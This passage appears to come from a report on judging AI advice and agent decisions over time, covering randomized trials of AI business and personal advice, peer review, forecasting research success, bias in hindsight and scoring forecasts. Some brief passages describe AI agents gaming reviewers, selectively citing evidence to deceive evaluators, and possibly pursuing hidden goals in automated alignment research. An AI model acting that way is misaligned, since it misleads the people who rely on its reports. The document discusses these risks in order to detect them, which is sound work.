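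The company can learn from the replay how much each change would cost, but not how likely it is to need that change. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 147 groups of later requirements from their benchmark. They judged that 85 depended on information that had not come up earlier, and that only 42 followed a direction earlier requests supported. Real projects may be more or less predictable, because the benchmark's tasks add requirements written for the test to real requests. Still, a company that tries to list future changes on the day of delivery should expect to miss many. The replay is most useful for ruling out a design that handles even the obvious changes badly.

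After delivery, the company should log the staff time and agent spending that each change takes, and which parts of the system had to change. Staff time matters even when agents write most of the code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found that people made almost nine in ten of the later commits (saved sets of changes) that modified agents' code. For comparison, the company could keep the rejected design and have an agent make the first few months' changes to it as well. If the chosen design adds 50% to the cost of each change, 16 changes to each design would usually be enough to detect it, but the log won't be enough to detect a 5% increase.

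A change can be expensive even when the agent chose well. If the company wrote in the brief that it planned to sell in Europe, the agent designed the system to handle only dollars, and allowing for other currencies would have cost little more, then the design was at fault. If a regulator introduces an unexpected reporting rule two years later, the requirements have changed, and the design may still have been the best choice at the time. If the system never met the brief, that is an ordinary defect, which better tests might have caught at delivery. To tell these cases apart, the company needs a written record, made at delivery, of what the agent knew and why it chose the design, because after two years of trouble with currencies, everyone will remember the need to support more than one as obvious.

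## Judging business and personal advice

A shopkeeper can't test a price cut on a copy of the shop, the way the payments company can test future changes on a copy of its code. The best way to judge business or personal advice is to offer it to a random half of a large group, wait, and compare the two halves. Researchers have rarely done this with AI advice. A trial in Kenya did wait for results, but only for about two months, and one in Britain waited only two to three weeks.

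### Small businesses in Kenya

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, including fast-food joints, poultry farms and internet cafés. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. A random half got a WhatsApp assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023). These owners could ask it unlimited questions, and each answer contained three to five suggestions with instructions for carrying them out.

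The other half got business guides from the International Labour Organization. Hardly anyone seems to have used the guides, but they served as a placebo. Owners reported their own profits, and people who have been given something may report better figures to please the researchers, so it helped to give both groups something.

Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began. They combined weekly and monthly profits and revenue into one index, and compared owners who started in the weaker half of the sample with those who started in the stronger half.

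| Owners | Effect of the assistant (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in profits or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | +3% to +4% |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% to −10% |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |

The average effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and a stricter cap on extreme values made it slightly negative. The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, because the confidence interval for the gain includes zero. Otis and colleagues planned this split before they saw the results, so the difference is less likely to be a fluke than if they had found it by searching the data. The size of the gap between the two groups is less certain, since it fell from 0.27 standard deviations in the 2024 paper to just over 0.20 in the version later published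 in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

Without a control group, the assistant would have seemed very effective. According to the appendix by Otis and colleagues, average monthly profit among owners with the assistant rose from about 19,000 to 26,000 Kenyan shillings, a gain of 37%. But profit in the control group rose by 28% over the same months. The full analysis, which included revenue and adjusted for differences between owners before the trial, found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

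### What the chat logs left out

A reviewer who read every conversation would have struggled to predict these results. Among owners who used the assistant, weaker ones received 22 suggestions on average and stronger ones 27, but the median was 15 in both groups and the answers were about the same length. The logs contain the advice, but its value depended on which suggestions an owner carried out and how customers responded.

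A milk seller asked an assistant what else to stock and picked "other dairy products" from its list. The assistant recommended asking customers what they wanted, finding a reliable supplier and starting with small quantities, which sounds sensible. The seller later reported that they had no reliable supplier and that customers disliked the new products, and eventually that yoghurt hadn't worked. The log includes this outcome, but it doesn't show how much the experiment cost or whether the seller would have done better by selling only milk.

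Otis and colleagues also changed their minds about why the assistant had helped some owners and harmed others. In the first version of the paper, they suggested, on weak evidence, that weaker owners had asked about harder problems, such as impending bankruptcy, which no adviser could easily solve. In a revision, they found no difference in the kinds of questions the two groups asked, and instead attributed the difference in results to which suggestions the owners carried out. Weaker owners tended to choose generic ones, such as advertising and cutting prices, while stronger owners found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent. The published version keeps this explanation.

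The appendix partly supports it. Among weaker owners, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when they described changes to their business, and access to the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. But 55% of the stronger owners in the control group also mentioned them, so discounts and advertising can't be bad for business in general. They may have been wrong for the weaker owners' businesses, but the trial did not test that.

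Otis and colleagues randomised access to the assistant, but not what owners asked it or which suggestions they followed, so the explanation could change while the main result stood. Each explanation implies a different remedy. If hard questions caused the losses, a buyer should limit the assistant to easier problems, but if owners chose badly among its suggestions, they need help choosing. David Holtz, one of the researchers, leans towards the second explanation and told Columbia Business School there is some evidence that human coaches can help. A buyer should test either remedy in a new trial before relying on it.

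### Personal advice in Britain

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran with 2,302 people. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The control group chatted with it about their hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. But those who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group right after the conversation, and by the follow-up there was no detectable difference.

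A buyer's verdict would therefore have depended on which outcome the buyer measured. Compared with a chat about hobbies, personal advice looked better on how many people acted on it, worse on how they felt that day, and no different on how they felt a few weeks later.

Expert review on the day the advice was given also would not have shown whether it helped, since advice can pass a safety review and still do no measurable good. Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors grade sample answers, then trained a filter on those grades to catch harmful advice. After checking the flagged messages by hand, they judged only 0.09% of everything the model wrote to be potentially harmful.

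People's own ratings were not much more informative. Just after the conversation, participants rated how concrete, safe and valuable the advice was, but none of these ratings reliably predicted whether they would follow it. Their stated intention to follow the advice and how surprising they found it did predict this.

At the follow-up, people who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. Their well-being had also improved more. The same pattern appeared among people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better a few weeks later, whatever the advice is. A company that surveyed only its own users would probably take the pattern as proof that its advice worked.

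The trial also can't show whether either conversation was better than none, because everyone talked to a chatbot. General well-being is a crude measure of advice about a particular problem, and three weeks is too short to judge much career advice. Someone who sensibly decides to retrain as a nurse could easily be poorer and more tired three weeks later.

Ratings may also change as people get used to an adviser. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. For some, the model remembered earlier conversations; for others, it had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire; for the rest, it had no personal information. People's ratings of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness to them depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A buyer therefore shouldn't compare ratings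 of an adviser its staff have used for months with ratings of one they started using yesterday. The last measurements were on the fifth day, so the study can't show whether anyone's relationships improved.

### When the first results point the wrong way

Judging advice after two months may also be less reliable than judging it after a year, because good changes often cost money before they make any. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used American census data from 2017 and 2021 to study manufacturers that adopted industrial AI. Productivity and profitability fell at first, particularly in older businesses, and gains came later, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Industrial AI is very different from advice over WhatsApp, but the weaker Kenyan businesses could in principle have been in a similar early dip. Price cuts and advertising cost money immediately, while any loyal customers they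 win arrive later. The trial ended too soon to tell, although nothing in it suggests that the losses would have reversed.

Human business training is a useful comparison because researchers have run more trials of it. Otis and colleagues cite a review in which in-person training raised profits by about 10% on average. Their estimate for the AI assistant was about a third of that. A trial would need roughly 6,000 owners to detect such a small effect reliably, nearly ten times as many as they had. The assistant cost only a few dollars per owner, compared with hundreds for most training programmes, so even a 3% gain could be good value.

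A longer trial can also make it hard to decide what counts as success. In *Learning to Quit?*, Bailey, Fehder and colleagues (2024) randomly offered short, intensive training to some of 553 American science and technology startups and followed them for several years. Startups with training were more likely to close, and closed sooner, but those that survived were more likely to raise outside funding.

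Closing a hopeless startup early may be one of the best things a founder can do, so the closures don't show that the training failed. The survivors' success doesn't show that it worked either, because closing weak businesses raises the average of those that remain. Suppose a chain has 100 branches and that, without an AI adviser, half would earn $100,000 a year and half $20,000. The adviser persuades the chain to close 25 of the weaker branches and changes nothing else. Average profit per open branch rises from $60,000 to about $73,000, even though no branch earns more and the chain's total profit falls by $500,000. Whether the closures were wise depends on what the chain does with the money and staff they free up.

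An experiment that the business school INSEAD ran in autumn 2025 found much larger effects than the Kenyan trial, but it did not test AI advice. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Hyunjin Kim and colleagues describe giving some of 515 startups case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Every startup got AI models and technical training, and the control group attended general entrepreneurship workshops instead of studying the cases, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

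Both groups had the same tools, so the difference must come from what founders learned about using them. This fits the Kenyan finding that access alone did little on average. The experiment can't show whether an AI model's recommendations were good, but it does show that researchers can run a randomised trial across hundreds of firms and measure sales within a few months.

The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup shouldn't expect to nearly double its revenue. The result is also early. In their registration of the trial, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) planned to check whether each startup was still operating six months after the programme, but the paper reporting the gains came out in March 2026, before six months had passed.

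The startups that studied the cases also wanted 39.5% less outside investment. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that AI lets firms grow with less capital. That is plausible, but founders who had become less ambitious would also want less investment. In Bailey and colleagues' trial, raising more outside funding counted as the good result. A buyer should decide before a trial whether more or less funding counts as an improvement, because afterwards it will be tempting to interpret either as good.

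These trials don't show how good AI advice is now, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are far behind the models of late 2026 and the owners and participants had little help in using them. The trials are mainly useful as examples of how to measure advice.

### A trial for a buyer with many branches

A buyer with hundreds of branches or clients can run its own trial. Suppose a chain of 400 cafés wants to know whether an AI adviser helps its managers. It should rank the cafés by last year's profit, pair them off in order, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which café gets the adviser. Both groups will then have a similar mix of strong and weak cafés. Cafés close enough to share customers should be in the same group, because a discount at one would take sales from another. The managers without the adviser should keep whatever help they have now, so that the chain can tell whether the adviser improves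 on it.

Last year's profits also make the trial more sensitive. Suppose yearly profits vary between cafés with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. By the formula for comparing two groups, 200 cafés in each would reliably reveal only an effect of 8.4% or more. But part of that variation is predictable, because a café in a busy station earns more every year. If the correlation between last year's profit and this year's is r, allowing for last year's profit multiplies the standard deviation by

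√(1 − r²)

With r = 0.8, the standard deviation falls from 30% to 18%, and the chain can detect an effect of about 5%. Finding out whether the adviser helps strong cafés more than weak ones is much harder, because the chain can only detect a gap of about 10% between the two effects. Detecting a gap of 5% would take four times as many cafés. The chain should therefore choose one or two such comparisons in advance and treat any other pattern as an idea to test in the next trial.

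Before the trial starts, the chain should write down the outcome it will judge by, such as total profit over 12 months, and the smallest gain that would justify the adviser's cost. It should check the results at three months only for serious harm, and decide beforehand how large a loss would end the trial.

Managers in both groups should record the changes they make each month and why. In Kenya, many owners without the assistant also cut prices or advertised, so a record from the advised cafés alone would make the adviser look responsible for changes that managers would have made anyway. The chain can also ask managers to rate the advice on the day they receive it, which is an easy way to catch suggestions that are confusing or obviously wrong. At the end, it can check whether the advice rated highest was followed by the best results. If it wasn't, the chain shouldn't rely on ratings when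 it chooses its next adviser.

The final comparison should count every café in the group the coin assigned it to, even if the manager ignored the adviser or the café closed. Leaving out managers who ignored the adviser would bring back the problem in the British trial, where people who followed advice did better whatever the advice was about.

An accountancy firm could do the same by offering the adviser to a random half of its clients. If the clients with the offer earn 3% more on average, and 60% of them use the adviser while nobody in the other group does, the gain per user is about 5% (3% divided by 0.6). This estimate holds only if the offer has no effect on clients who turn it down. It is also an average for clients who accept, and may be wrong for the rest.

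The provider will probably release a new model before the year is over. If the chain switches every advised café to it halfway through, the final result will reflect a mixture of the two models. The chain would do better to keep the old model in a random half of the advised cafés, if the provider still offers it, and move the rest to the new one. With only 100 cafés on each model, the chain could detect a difference of about 7%, enough to notice if the new adviser is much worse. The 200 cafés without an adviser should stay without one until the 12 months are up, even if the managers who have one like it a lot.

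## Judging the choice of research direction

A laboratory can't compare its research programme with the ones it turned down, whereas a café chain can compare cafés with and without an adviser. The laboratory can usually check each result, but those checks don't show whether the programme was worth choosing.

### Checking an answer and choosing a question

These two judgments are clearly separate in mathematics. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof also existed in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People still had to check that the Lean statement matched the conjecture, but they didn't have to wait years to learn whether the proof was correct.

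Lean can't show whether the conjecture was worth proving, because a computer can check a pointless theorem as easily as an important one. Mathematicians had already made that judgment, having worked on the conjecture for decades and knowing that other famous problems depended on it. A laboratory that asks an agent what to study for the next three years is delegating the judgment of what is worth working on.

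AI companies now delegate a good deal of their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements that would let the public follow progress inside the companies, including how much of the research AI does. According to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and Claude worked under human supervision. An agent can also lead a project that someone else decided was worth doing.

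Some evidence suggests that Claude is getting better at smaller choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But a researcher can often find out within days whether a next step helped, which isn't true of a three-year programme. METR's outside review of Anthropic has a similar limit. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but only on "well specified tasks".

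### What peer review can predict

Scientists have long had to judge research before they know how much it will matter. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). One committee accepted 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process and the other accepted 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that a second round of reviewing would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

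More reviewers would make these decisions more consistent. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for how harsh or generous each reviewer was, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Averaging more opinions reduces that noise, though each extra reviewer helps less than the one before. But consistent decisions can still be wrong, since two committees that accepted papers purely on their number of references would agree perfectly.

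Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had received. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores predicted citations perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't predict them at all.

| Papers | Reviewers' judgment | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Overall quality | 0.05 |
| Accepted | Potential for major impact | 0.16 |
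| Rejected | Overall quality | 0.22 |

The first correlation is too small to distinguish from zero. The second is probably real, but reviewers' opinions about impact accounted for only about 3% of the variation in citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. Reviewers still made some big mistakes in rejecting papers, since the most cited rejected paper that Cortes and Lawrence traced had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

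The result for accepted papers makes the reviewers look a little worse than they were, because those papers had all scored well enough to get in, and scores that differ only slightly can't predict much. But the reviewers were judging finished papers with results, while someone choosing a research programme has to judge it before there are any.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of worth, especially in the first few years. Suppose one paper improves a popular method and gets 30 citations a year for three years, then none. Another opens up a new topic and gets two citations in its first year, and that number doubles every year. The first paper leads by 90 citations to 14 after three years, but trails by 90 to 126 after six. A laboratory that reviewed its programmes by citations every three years would have cancelled the research behind the second paper.

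### Ideas before and after someone tries them

A quicker test is to carry out an idea on a small scale. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and gave each one a randomly chosen idea from a topic they knew. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Expert reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. In an earlier study, similar reviewers had scored the same ideas before anyone carried them out.

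| Ideas | Overall score before (out of 10) | Overall score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Human | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas dropped about three times as much as the human ideas, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The human ideas also finished ahead, but with only 43 ideas, that lead could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas by more than the human ideas, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

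The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, many of them scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote of an idea for reducing bias that its value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Afterwards they could see when a method barely beat a simple prompt, cost too much to run or had not been compared with earlier work.

Some AI ideas also relied on plans that nobody was likely to carry out. One proposed asking native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, and reviewers were excited about this. The researcher assigned the idea used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for having no human ratings. Researchers dropped human ratings in this way from six of the 24 AI ideas. Si and colleagues reran the analysis without those six ideas, and the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly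 more than those of the human ideas.

These ideas came from a 2024 model and covered only new ways of prompting language models, which researchers could test within three months. Even so, the 43 projects took about 4,400 hours. The final scores were still opinions about short papers, so they are subject to the problems that Cortes and Lawrence found. But the reviewers had evidence that hadn't existed when they judged the ideas on paper.

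### Whether AI can predict which ideas will succeed

If a model could predict the results of such experiments, a laboratory would need to run fewer of them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from past papers and gave it a tool for finding related work. The system predicted which idea in each pair would do better on a set of benchmarks. It was right 77% of the time on newer papers, while ordinary models of the time did no better than guessing.

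On a harder set of 45 pairs, the system got 29 right and a majority vote of five human experts got 22. That gap could be due to chance, and each expert spent only about nine minutes on a pair. Still, the experts were right only about half the time, which is a reason for caution about relying on a panel. On unpublished ideas that researchers had already tried, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

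*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used public leaderboards to build a larger set of 11,488 pairs. A small model trained on most of these pairs picked the winner in 77.1% of the rest, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. But leaderboards don't include ideas that failed so badly that nobody published them, which are the ones a laboratory would most like to avoid.

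This is useful when a wrong choice does little harm. If a laboratory has 100 pairs of ideas and can test only one from each, a system that is right 64% of the time will choose the better idea in about 64 pairs, compared with about 50 for a coin toss. But both ideas in a pair have the same goal and are compared on a benchmark, whereas a laboratory choosing between two different questions has no shared benchmark. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) makes a related distinction between forecasting an outcome and choosing what a particular project should do next.

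Citations allow a comparison between papers on different questions. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, where one paper in each pair had many more citations. Their best model picked the more cited paper 82.7% of the time from the titles, abstracts and dates. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period.

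These scores look far better than those of the NeurIPS reviewers, but the task was easier. Tong and colleagues chose pairs with a large gap in citations, while the accepted NeurIPS papers had all passed the same selection. The 2025 papers had also had little time to collect citations, so the model may have succeeded largely by recognising popular topics. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, call citations a "noisy but scalable proxy" and train a model to propose ideas that should attract them. If many laboratories chose their research this way, they would probably crowd into the same topics, and the resulting citations would seem to confirm their choices.

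*IdeaTaste* (2026) scores models by how closely their proposals match what a research community went on to do. Models were better at identifying the community's general directions than the specific approaches it chose. A model can score well on this measure by predicting a community's bad choices. For example, most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, so a model that predicted their research perfectly would have proposed more work on the aether.

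Other tests come closer to measuring whether a model's choices are good. In *TasteVal* (2026), models and 24 human researchers designed experiments on eight AI research problems with the same budgets. With 40 hours on a graphics processor, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline. But the problems were fixed in advance and easy to verify, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can choose a problem.

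In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank small experiments based on recent papers. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than taking the first experiment the model wrote down. The models seem much better at producing worthwhile experiments than at choosing between them.

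Kanke could find this out only because the agent also ran the experiments that the models had ranked low. A laboratory can do the same on a small scale before it commits to a programme. It could ask its agent to propose and rank six programmes, then spend a month on the first experiments of all six, not just the top choice. If the top choice does no better than the rest, the laboratory has little reason to trust the ranking. This works less well for a programme that needs two years of preparation before its first result, because a one-month trial will make it look worse than it is.

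### When the research is about AI safety

Most sciences can survive a poor choice of direction. Physicists gave up the aether after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905, and their mistake had mainly wasted effort. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that we can't count on mistakes in alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) being so harmless. The paper criticizes a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to make the next, more capable agents safe. Someone then has to estimate how likely the new agents are to be secretly pursuing their own goals, and decide whether to deploy them.

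Researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does. They have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can learn from the results about the powerful model. Measurement is easier in capabilities research, which aims to make models more able, because a benchmark usually measures roughly what the researchers want.

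The researchers must then combine many pieces of evidence. These may share a flaw, which can make the conclusion badly wrong even if each piece is correct as far as it goes. Suppose a laboratory starts out thinking a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is safe become 1,024 to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the results would then be no evidence either way, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 5%, or fifty times higher.

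A good research director might prevent this by funding work that doesn't depend on the theory. But steering research is itself a fuzzy task that people misjudge, and agents trained on human approval may learn the same errors. They may also produce more papers than people can read carefully, and because many agents share the same training, they may all overlook the same gap.

In other fields, later results tend to expose such mistakes. In alignment, the first clear sign of one could be a dangerous system already in use, though researchers disagree about whether people would notice smaller failures in time to correct them. The paper concludes that agents must do this work reliably the first time, and that nobody yet has a dependable way to train them to do so. It explains persuasively how things could go wrong but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

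### How much research can be tested

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more hopeful view in 2025, based on dividing research by how people can evaluate it. Some research tries to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Some is like ordinary science, in which people run experiments and argue about what they mean. The rest is what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods such as proofs are much help. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions.

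On this view, much of alignment research is no harder to judge than biology. Suppose two teams measure how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal. The first gets one millisecond and the second gets ten, and both get the same answers when they repeat their experiments. Then someone suggests that the first team measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Coming up with that explanation takes conceptual thinking, but another experiment can test it.

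Companies that want AI to do biology or physics therefore have a commercial reason to make it good at this kind of thinking, and the skill may carry over to alignment. It is less likely to help with more philosophical questions, or with predictions about systems that don't exist yet, where experiments can't correct a model's mistakes during training.

A serious objection is that people can test only the ideas an agent gives them. They can usually check whether a flaw it points out in a research plan is real, but if it reports no flaws, they can't easily confirm that it hasn't missed one. Similarly, a laboratory can investigate the six research programmes its agent proposes but may never learn about a seventh that would have been better than all of them.

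Models may also be getting better at hard-to-judge research before anyone notices. One researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years, to write the code for an early experiment in AI safety. In it, two players reveal a few pixels of an image at a time to argue about which digit it shows. One player is lying, and a judge must decide which to believe. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5. But the researcher had also listed 14 requirements for a correct program, and the number that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Anyone who recorded only success or failure would have seen almost no progress for years, then a sudden leap.

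A laboratory that rejects all its agent's proposals could make the same mistake, so it should record how far each one falls short. It could then compare proposals from successive models to see whether the proposals are getting closer to something it would use. But the researcher could list the 14 requirements because others had already done and published the experiment. For a programme nobody has tried, the laboratory would have to write its own list, and it could easily leave out the requirement that turns out to matter most.

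## Recording reasons and forecasts at delivery and scoring them later

The laboratory should write its list of requirements before it sees any results, because people find it hard to judge a decision fairly once they know how it turned out. The kitchen-equipment maker will have the same problem if it waits three years to ask whether the advice to enter Brazil was good. By then its managers will know how the venture went and will no longer remember accurately what they expected.

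### How results distort judgment

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what the judge already knew about the decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it.

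The students knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so the outcome should have made no difference. They rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, successes scored 0.70 points higher than failures.

Each student saw both endings, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by showing 692 people one ending each. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but even the 44 who thought it shouldn't gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 compared with 0.96). Telling managers to ignore the result therefore probably won't be enough.

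People also judge a choice partly by how the rejected option would have turned out. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man takes a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, if a competitor enters Brazil and fails, a decision to stay out will look wise, whatever the reasons for it were.

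Hindsight bias is a separate problem, in which people who know what happened overestimate how predictable it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes an experiment in which students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who didn't know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Over several such stories, learning of an outcome made it seem 10.8 percentage points more likely. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the gap was still 9.2 points.

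FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one successful replication of this experiment, with 890 people, and two failures. A related study of memory is more useful to a buyer. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Three to six months later, the researchers asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, 84% remembered giving higher probabilities than they had, according to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence.

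A written forecast solves the memory problem, but the result can still influence how people judge the reasoning. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people showed less outcome bias when they first had to consider the decision-makers' intentions, so managers should at least reread the memo before they look at the sales figures. Better still, they could give it to someone who doesn't know how the venture went.

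### When reasoning is better evidence than results

A reviewer who can recognise good reasoning may learn more from one memo than from several results. Suppose again that a good agent's advice succeeds 60% of the time and a poor one's 40%, and that a reviewer approves 70% of good agents' memos and 30% of poor agents'. One success multiplies the odds that the agent is good by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). One approval multiplies them by 2.3 (0.7/0.3), about as much as two more successes than failures would. A good agent needs ten decisions on average to build that lead. At two decisions a year, that would take the kitchen-equipment maker five years, plus the wait for the last results.

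The advantage disappears if the agent has learned to write whatever reviewers approve of. If reviewers approve 95% of good agents' memos and 90% of poor agents', an approval multiplies the odds that the agent is good by only 1.06, and a single success is much better evidence. Baron and Hershey similarly consider it fair to judge people by outcomes when they know a lot that their evaluators don't, especially if they have a motive to deceive the evaluators about it. For example, an AI agent may have read a thousand documents about Brazil and cited only the twenty that support its recommendation.

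The stated reasons may also have had little to do with the recommendation. The firm can test this by changing one fact and running the agent again. If the agent gives low import tariffs as its main reason for choosing Brazil, but still recommends Brazil after the firm triples the tariffs in the brief, tariffs were not the main reason. The firm should run each version several times, because the recommendation may vary by chance.

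### What to put in the record

A decision record can be short, but the firm has to complete it at delivery and keep a copy that the agent can't edit. For the Brazilian venture, it might contain:

- The options the agent rejected, and why. It passed over Mexico because two large competitors were already there, and expansion at home because sales had stopped growing.
- The assumptions behind the advice. Import tariffs stay below 20%, and the Brazilian currency loses no more than 15% of its value against the dollar.
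- Forecasts, each with a date and a probability.
- The result that would count as failure, such as third-year sales below $2 million or total losses above $3 million.

Like the payments company's design record, the assumptions help the firm tell bad reasoning from bad luck. If tariffs double and the venture fails, the advice may still have been sound. The definition of failure matters because a firm that has spent three years on a venture will be tempted to call $1.8 million in sales a promising start.

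Forecasts take the most work, because memos tend to be vague. Suppose the agent's memo concludes that "Brazil offers strong demand and a quick route to market, and the business should reach a healthy size within a few years". Almost any result would fit that. The firm could turn it into five forecasts and ask a rival agent for its own probabilities:

| Months after delivery | Forecast | Adviser A | Adviser B |
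|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A Brazilian distributor signs a contract to sell the firm's products | 90% | 70% |
| 6 | Regulators approve the first ten products for sale | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | Sales so far exceed $500,000 | 70% | 40% |
| 24 | The largest local competitor has not cut its list prices by more than 10% | 60% | 65% |
| 36 | Third-year sales exceed $5 million | 55% | 35% |

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends short-term questions that are closely related to the long-term outcome but only weakly related to each other. These five questions test different parts of the argument, but they aren't fully independent, because the firm can hardly reach $500,000 in sales without a distributor.

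### Scoring the forecasts

A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. The best known is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

To see why the rule is proper, suppose an adviser believes that an event has probability p but states f. Its expected score is

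p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

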